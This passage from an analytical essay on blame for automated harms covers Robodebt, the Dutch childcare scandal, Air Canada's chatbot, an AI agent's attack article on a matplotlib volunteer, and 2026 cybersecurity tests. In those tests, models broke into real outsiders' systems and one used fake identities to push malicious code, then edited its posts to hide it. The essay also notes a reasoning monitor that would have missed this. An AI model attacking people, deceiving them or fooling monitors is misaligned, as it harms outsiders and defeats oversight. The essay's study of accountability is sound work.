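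Disciplinary inquiries went further down the hierarchy. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, through carelessness, lack of integrity or misleading others. Only the four who still worked for the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. The rest, who had retired or resigned, included two former department heads, Campbell and Renée Leon, who had committed 25 of the breaches, according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS). The two must disclose the findings if they apply for public service work.

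Leaving a job doesn't make anyone less blameworthy, so this rule put the sanctions in the wrong places. Even if each of the four deserved their penalty, the rule displaced blame overall, because the people with the most authority could avoid a penalty by leaving. SBS News reported that the taskforce thought no one person was wholly to blame and described a chain reaction of individual failures. This is the problem of many hands, though several of the people involved had done something seriously wrong.

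In June 2026 a court approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each, on top of an earlier $112 million settlement. Lawyers had reopened that settlement because it didn't take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says payments are due before the end of 2026, and that the government planned a law to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

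This money comes from taxpayers, including the victims, and costs the people who ran the scheme nothing. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) interviewed Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse. In 2017, just after her maternity leave, the government took $11,500 from her bank account without warning, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She found the lack of consequences for those involved "grossly disappointing but not surprising", a complaint that more money wouldn't address.

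### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers most of their childcare costs, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled. After a widely reported fraud by organised gangs in 2013, politicians wanted the authority to be much stricter.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. The model was trained on past applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a score between 0 and 1. Officials then examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority didn't need that information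 to assess the risk. It also found that staff had used nationality when investigating suspected organised fraud, for example by pulling the records of every applicant with Ghanaian nationality after a report about some of them.

Much of the harm began without the model. In 2014 a special team of investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of more than 200 parents who used it, without establishing that any of them had cheated.

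The all-or-nothing repayment rule made mistakes ruinous. Suppose a family received €12,000 in a year and should have paid €1,000 of the childcare costs itself, but could prove only €800. The family had to repay the full €12,000, not an amount in proportion to the missing €200. Officials also refused an affordable payment plan to parents they judged to have acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Many families lost their savings or went deeply into debt.

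This rule came from the tax authority's reading of the law, not from software. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until it reversed itself in October 2019. A parliamentary committee chaired by Chris van Dam concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers and officials, as well as parliament for passing harsh legislation and judges for upholding it for so long. A broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), also faulted all three branches of government and warned that something similar could happen again.

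The severity therefore expressed a policy that many people shared. The use of nationality is easier to trace to a person, since somebody decided to give the model that information. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority, which attributes the discrimination to the organisation as a whole. But perhaps no official ever decided *how much* a foreign passport should count against a parent, because a model that learns from examples derives its weights from those examples. In this respect the Dutch model resembles Ana's agent in the goal version, although its designers gave it the objectionable criterion, whereas Ana's agent found one itself.

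Parents who asked for reasons got very little. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who checked a high-scoring application received no information about why the model had given it that score, so couldn't have told the parents why they were under suspicion. The demand for repayment was different because a person had applied a rule and could have said which receipt was missing, but often nobody did. Some parents who requested their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

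The Dutch tax authority received a legal warning, as happened in Australia. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and ought to compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for redress.

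### Resigning together

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. He said the whole system had failed, so ministers could only take responsibility jointly. One junior minister, Menno Snel, had already resigned over the affair in December 2019. In January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for this kind of public task.

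A collective resignation is bound to be inaccurate as a judgment about blame, because it treats every minister alike, whether they knew how the parents were being treated, should have known, or had an unrelated portfolio. It makes more sense as an acknowledgement. By resigning, the Dutch cabinet publicly accepted that the government had wronged these families and that the wrong was serious enough to lose office over. Nobody in Australia did anything comparable over Robodebt.

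The ministers gave up little in making this acknowledgement, however, which makes it less convincing. An election was due two months later, and they stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won the most seats, and he began another term as prime minister in January 2022. Voters had the chance to remove him, which is a kind of accountability, but they were judging everything he had done, and most of them weren't victims.

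The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, however small the original loss. About 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000. The flat sum spares parents from proving their losses to the institution that had disbelieved them. But those who lost more than €30,000 have to apply separately and prove their losses, which puts them in much the same position as before. In 2025 the government aimed to finish the work by the end of 2027, which would leave families waiting for decisions throughout 2026, more than five years after the cabinet resigned over their treatment.

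### Were these ordinary failures of government?

One could object that neither case has much to do with automation. Dutch officials did not need an algorithm to demand €12,000 over a missing €200, and officials ignored lawyers, kept bad news from ministers and hounded poor people for money long before they had computers.

The objection is largely right about responsibility. Matthias's argument applies only to harms that nobody could control or foresee. Robodebt's designers controlled the rule and had figures showing that it gave wrong answers, and the Dutch authority had a memo from its own lawyer. Many people in both countries met the conditions for blame, and the main thing lacking was sanctions. The lack of punishment doesn't mean that nobody was guilty, so these scandals are not examples of a responsibility gap.

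Automation did change how Australia used income averaging. Staff had used averaging before Robodebt, as the scheme's defenders often pointed out, but the Royal Commission found that they had done so seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that the result would be reliable. The anti-corruption commission heard that averaging was a long-standing last resort for when an officer had looked for information and couldn't find enough. Two of the scheme's designers, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, sincerely believed that Robodebt did the same thing in principle.

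Robodebt used the same formula as the old process, but under the old process an officer first tried to find out whether it suited the case. An officer who telephoned Mia's employer would have learned when she started work, and she would have had no debt. Robodebt left out this check, which had made the old process expensive. The anti-corruption commission notes that the projected savings depended on averaging income automatically whenever people didn't provide the information. Without automation, the department would have had to hire a great many officers to reach so many people, and the proposal might never have looked like a saving. The department still had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

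Automation made less difference in the Netherlands. The model unfairly influenced which parents officials scrutinised, but a parent picked at random would have faced the same all-or-nothing rule about missing receipts. The Dutch case also shows the limits of human review. Officials looked at the files and judges heard the appeals, yet for years most of them applied the rule as it stood. A person who handles each case can object to an injustice, but that helps only if they recognise it and someone listens.

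Automation also reduced the number of people to blame. If officers had averaged incomes by hand without checking, thousands of them would each have wronged a few recipients, and each could have said they were following instructions. Because software did the averaging, the blame lay mostly with what the Australian Public Service Commission calls "a relatively small number of public servants" and the ministers who defended them. A fixed rule concentrates responsibility in the people who choose it. An AI agent that developed its own way of detecting overpayments could replace the same officers without anyone having chosen the method.

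## Harms by company chatbots and AI agents

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, false advice that cost him hundreds of dollars. Nobody at the airline seems to have decided to mislead grieving passengers. Robodebt's software had applied a rule that officials chose. The chatbot was a little less constrained, because it had to respond to whatever a customer typed, and the AI agents in two cases from 2026 were far less constrained.

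### False advice about bereavement fares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The decision quotes part of the reply from the airline's chatbot, which said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page saying that the airline didn't accept such claims after travel.

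Moffatt booked flights at full price, applied for the refund six days later and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's advice. An Air Canada representative admitted the advice contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still wouldn't pay the refund, though it later said it had offered a $200 coupon (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars).

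Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal described this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", though the airline may never have put it that way. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline's own version is even odder, because it would also excuse the airline for whatever its human staff told customers.

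Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. Air Canada said the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but it didn't explain why customers should check one part of the site against another.

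Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The award seems to be $10 too low, because the two fares listed in the decision add up to $1,640.36 but Rivers used $1,630.36 as the total Moffatt had paid. Readers can find this error because Rivers wrote out his calculation, but nobody could check the chatbot's advice in the same way. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it was, and no one explained why it gave that answer.

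Without that explanation, we can't tell whose mistake it was. It was an employee's if someone typed the wrong rule into a script, but if the chatbot composed the sentence itself, perhaps nobody had ever written or believed it. The tribunal didn't have to find out, because the statement was legally the airline's either way, just as the Munich court held that Google's AI summaries were Google's own statements. Nothing suggests that the advice expressed anyone's attitude to bereaved customers, so it was probably attributable to no one in Shoemaker's strict sense.

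The managers who put the chatbot on the website are answerable for that decision and for how they checked what it told people. The airline didn't explain either to the tribunal. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care, but he had no evidence about how anyone had tested the chatbot, so he seems to have held the airline's silence against it. He did so explicitly when the airline produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. This is a sensible way to settle a small claim, but it doesn't establish that any particular person was careless.

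Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. If that employee had given the wrong rule, the airline would have owed the same money, but Moffatt could have asked how the mistake happened and perhaps learned that the employee had misread the policy. Moffatt could not get such an explanation from the chatbot, and this was a real but minor loss.

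The strongest case for blaming anyone concerns the decision to keep the money after the airline admitted in February 2023 that the advice was misleading. Whoever made that decision knew that a customer had relied on the airline's own website while arranging to travel after a death. A person made the decision, and Moffatt could fairly resent it however the chatbot worked. The representative who admitted the error may have had no say in the decision, like the bankers who had to explain refusals they couldn't reverse.

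### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to its code. Willison (2026) describes the change as a response to a request for a minor speed improvement that the project had labelled a good first task. The account clearly belonged to an AI agent, and Shambaugh declined the change. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then published a 1,100-word article attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. The article's web address, preserved in a copy of Shambaugh's write-up at Longterm Wiki, dates it to 11 February.

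Shambaugh investigated the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up AI agents with their own accounts and leave them running. Records from GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code, show that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. It later posted an apology, but the article stayed online.

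The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, propose the changes to the projects concerned, and blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read the article before the agent published it. After it reported that people were angry, they told it to act more professionally.

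The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, known as its "soul" document. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not back down when it was right. The agent was also not to be an asshole or leak private information, but everything else was fair game. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared, so the agent may have written them.

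Much of this is impossible to confirm. In one sentence of the denial, the operator wrote that they *did* tell the agent what to say, presumably because they left out a "not". Shambaugh estimated a 75% probability that the agent acted without the operator's direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had pretended to be an agent. The agent's speed and round-the-clock activity supported the first explanation. But the operator could have sent it instructions at any time during those 59 hours, and nobody outside had a record of their messages.

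Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario doesn't matter much, because each one shows that personal attacks have become easy to make and hard to trace. He is right about the danger to other people, but what he can hold against the operator depends heavily on the scenario. If the operator ordered or wrote the article, this was ordinary harassment, attributable to them in every sense, and they were fully to blame. If the agent acted alone, the operator's fault was fairly serious carelessness, because they gave it a public blog, told it to deal with people as it liked and asked it not to consult them.

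The Shamblog also notes that the personality file is tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. This weakens the case for blaming the operator a little, since someone who writes ordinary, if cocky, instructions has less reason to expect a campaign against a stranger. But the operator needed to foresee only the kind of harm, and an agent that has strong opinions, doesn't back down and publishes without review is likely to insult somebody eventually.

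The operator became more blameworthy once they knew about the article. They chose to leave it online and keep the agent running, just as Ana would be choosing to let Ben's rejection stand. They never explained why they kept the agent running for six days. Shambaugh suspects that they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out to stop it. If so, the delay showed how little his reputation mattered to them, regardless of who wrote the attack.

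The agent also argued about its operator's responsibility, in a comment that The Shamblog reprints. It wrote that a boss can correct or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its instructions. It also wrote that a boss who says "don't do that again" after the event is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand. This is backwards, because failing to urge restraint is part of what the operator did wrong. Operators can also do more than add a note. This one ended the experiment by deleting the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

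### Can an anonymous person answer?

Anonymity doesn't make the operator less answerable. It still makes sense to ask them why they left the agent unsupervised, and they did say why they had set it up. Shambaugh could also pass on requests, including one to shut the agent down. But he couldn't test the replies. A named person who gives a false account risks having colleagues, employers or a court contradict it. The anonymous operator faced almost no such risk, and deleting the machine removed records that might have confirmed or disproved their story. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so that some public record would survive.

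Accountability suffers more. Shambaugh could at least use his blog to try to make the operator understand what they had done, but he thought their apology half-hearted and couldn't impose any lasting penalty on them. He had found clues to where they lived and what sort of person they were, but kept these to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. This was wise as well as generous, since strangers acting on a few clues could easily have blamed someone with no connection to the agent.

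The developers of the underlying models are also hard to question. The operator switched between several companies' models, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. In a post about failures of this kind, researchers at Anthropic described the incident as a real-world warning sign. Any developer who releases models for use in agents has to answer for how likely those models are to act against people who obstruct them. But it would be hard to show which developer owed Shambaugh an answer for this article.

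Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran a story about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that someone had asked a chatbot to collect quotes and that it had invented them when it couldn't open his blog. The site admitted that AI had fabricated them, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. If Shambaugh's guess is right, the reporter did not intend the false quotations, just as the operator says they did not intend the attack. But in the reporter's case, readers knew who had delegated the work, and they responded with over 1,300 comments on the site's statement.

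Shambaugh wants rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and make operators liable. The operator was already morally responsible without them, but such rules would give the next person who is attacked someone to hold responsible. They would work less well for free models that people run on their own computers, because no company can see who is using them.

### Attacks during security tests

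In July and August 2026, developers and a government tester disclosed that models undergoing security tests had attacked real people and organisations. Anthropic examined four of its own incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. In each, testers told a Claude model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and said the model had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a setup mistake gave the models internet access. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

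| Claude model | What it did to outsiders | How it treated signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into other people's accounts | Decided it was using a copy of the internet, then stopped when it found that it wasn't |
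| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded users' data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

The other case comes from *Incident Report*, published in August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer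 refused the code.

AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm. But it is possible to wrong someone without harming them. A human who had treated the maintainer this way would owe them an explanation and an apology, even though the attempt failed.

Both organisations had asked for an attack, so the harm was closer to their request than Ben's rejection was to Ana's goal. Sparrow's artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target. Likewise, people who tell a model to break into a computer can foresee that it may break into the wrong one. They are answerable for the precautions they took, and for the harm itself to the extent that better precautions would have prevented it. The loss premise in Matthias's argument is therefore weak here, even though the models chose their victims without anyone's knowledge.

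A human tester would also have been to blame in these cases. Suppose a security consultant is told that her exercise is a simulation, sees plenty of signs that it isn't, and carries on for another ten hours because she wants to finish. She would be gravely at fault, and her employer would be at fault for supervising her badly. If a model does the same thing, the employer is still at fault, but nobody bears the blame that the consultant would have borne, unless the model can.

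### What each body accepted

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. At the time, the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements about them.

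The new explanation was that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on. Researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the targets were real, then let the model continue. It acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system.

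The change of explanation made Anthropic look worse, because an operational failure would have come largely from the partner's setup, whereas a fault in the model's reasoning comes from how Anthropic trained it. OpenAI made a similar correction after its models intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

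Anthropic also accepted that its checks before release had given it no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and couldn't be solved by permitted means. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January and became known only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic notified the people affected and agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

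Anthropic's most important admission for assessing blame is that it had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. It knew the kind of risk, even if it didn't know how severe it could be, so its failure to check that the tests were really offline is harder to excuse. How much blame anyone deserves still depends on who knew of those reports and had authority over the tests, and the company's account mostly describes what "we" did, not what particular people did.

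AISI had less reason to be surprised that its models reached the internet, since it had deliberately given them access. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards to test the models at their most capable. It accepted that it hadn't reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the model exceeded its limits, but the same behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions.

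AISI had never told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that trained models needed that instruction. It relied on the developers' training to restrain the models, while Anthropic, in its own tests, relied on a partner's setup to contain them. To their credit, neither organisation blamed the other's safeguard, which could easily have made this a problem of many hands. Anthropic says its models should behave properly even when the containment fails, and AISI says the containment should hold even when models misbehave.

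Under Porter's test, blame depends on whether a delegator's purpose was good enough to justify the risk to others. Checking whether a model is dangerous before its public release is a better purpose than a trip to the supermarket. But the maintainer hadn't agreed to take part and couldn't refuse, and AISI could have pursued the same purpose with tighter limits on internet access. AISI also has little excuse for assuming that models won't behave dangerously, because it exists to find out whether they do.

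### Calling a model reckless or dishonest

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called Mythos 5's treatment of the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". Applied to a person, that would be an accusation that they knew what they were saying was false and meant a real person to believe it.

Whether Mythos 5 was dishonest in using fake identities depends on how seriously to take its frequent statements that the maintainer was simulated. Deceiving a character in an exercise is no more dishonest than bluffing at poker, though the identities were false whatever the model believed.

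Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI. They took the model's summary of its own work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulated environment. Once they had added about four pieces, most of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and outside the rules. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces added. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

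Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

The model often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It sometimes concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such tools too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. A person who persuades himself that his victims don't exist because he wants to finish a job is to blame for not looking harder.

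The experiments suggest that Mythos 5's statements about the maintainer had little influence on what it did. A person who spoke this way would either not believe what they said or not care whether it was true. Neither description easily fits a model that may say one thing while working and another when questioned. In the incident it studied in September, Anthropic found "weak" evidence inside Mythos 5 that the model's statements sometimes didn't match its internal state, which isn't enough to establish that it lied.

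"Reckless" is easier to defend because Anthropic defines it by behaviour, as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. In this sense, the word describes a trait that is useful to know about, though having it doesn't make the model a fitting target of resentment. In a replica of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

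Calling a model reckless doesn't take any blame away from people. It is likely to add some, because a company that describes its own model this way can't later say it had no idea how the model might behave. Semafor points out that, under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Anthropic therefore set the standard that its model violated, and it is answerable for the training that was supposed to make the model meet that standard.

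Developers can also be misled by what models write. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. It is also unclear how much newer models have improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether these models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests. If they behave better because they recognise tests, good test results give the next maintainer very little assurance about how they will behave in real use.

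### What regulators asked

The disclosures were mostly voluntary, so the organisations could choose when to publish and which questions to answer. In its first statement about the AISI incident, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about testing and promised an investigation. The detailed reply came in October. In the meantime, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had released a new model without giving it to AISI first, which it had never done before. AISI included that model in its October experiments, but by then it was too late to warn anyone before the release.

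The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability and about when companies must disclose such events. In the United States, sponsors of the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act said AISI's findings made the bill more urgent, according to Callahan (2026) in *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation*.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It had opened an inquiry into AI companies that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to a source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand was more than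 50 pages long and the agency planned to make top executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

A subpoena doesn't establish fault, but it lets someone other than the company choose the questions, and testimony could identify who approved the tests and what they knew. That would help others fairly blame or excuse individuals instead of the company as a whole. But the FTC's inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive wasn't acting as Anthropic's customer, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't hired it to test them. The inquiry may therefore leave out much of what AI companies owe people who don't use their products.
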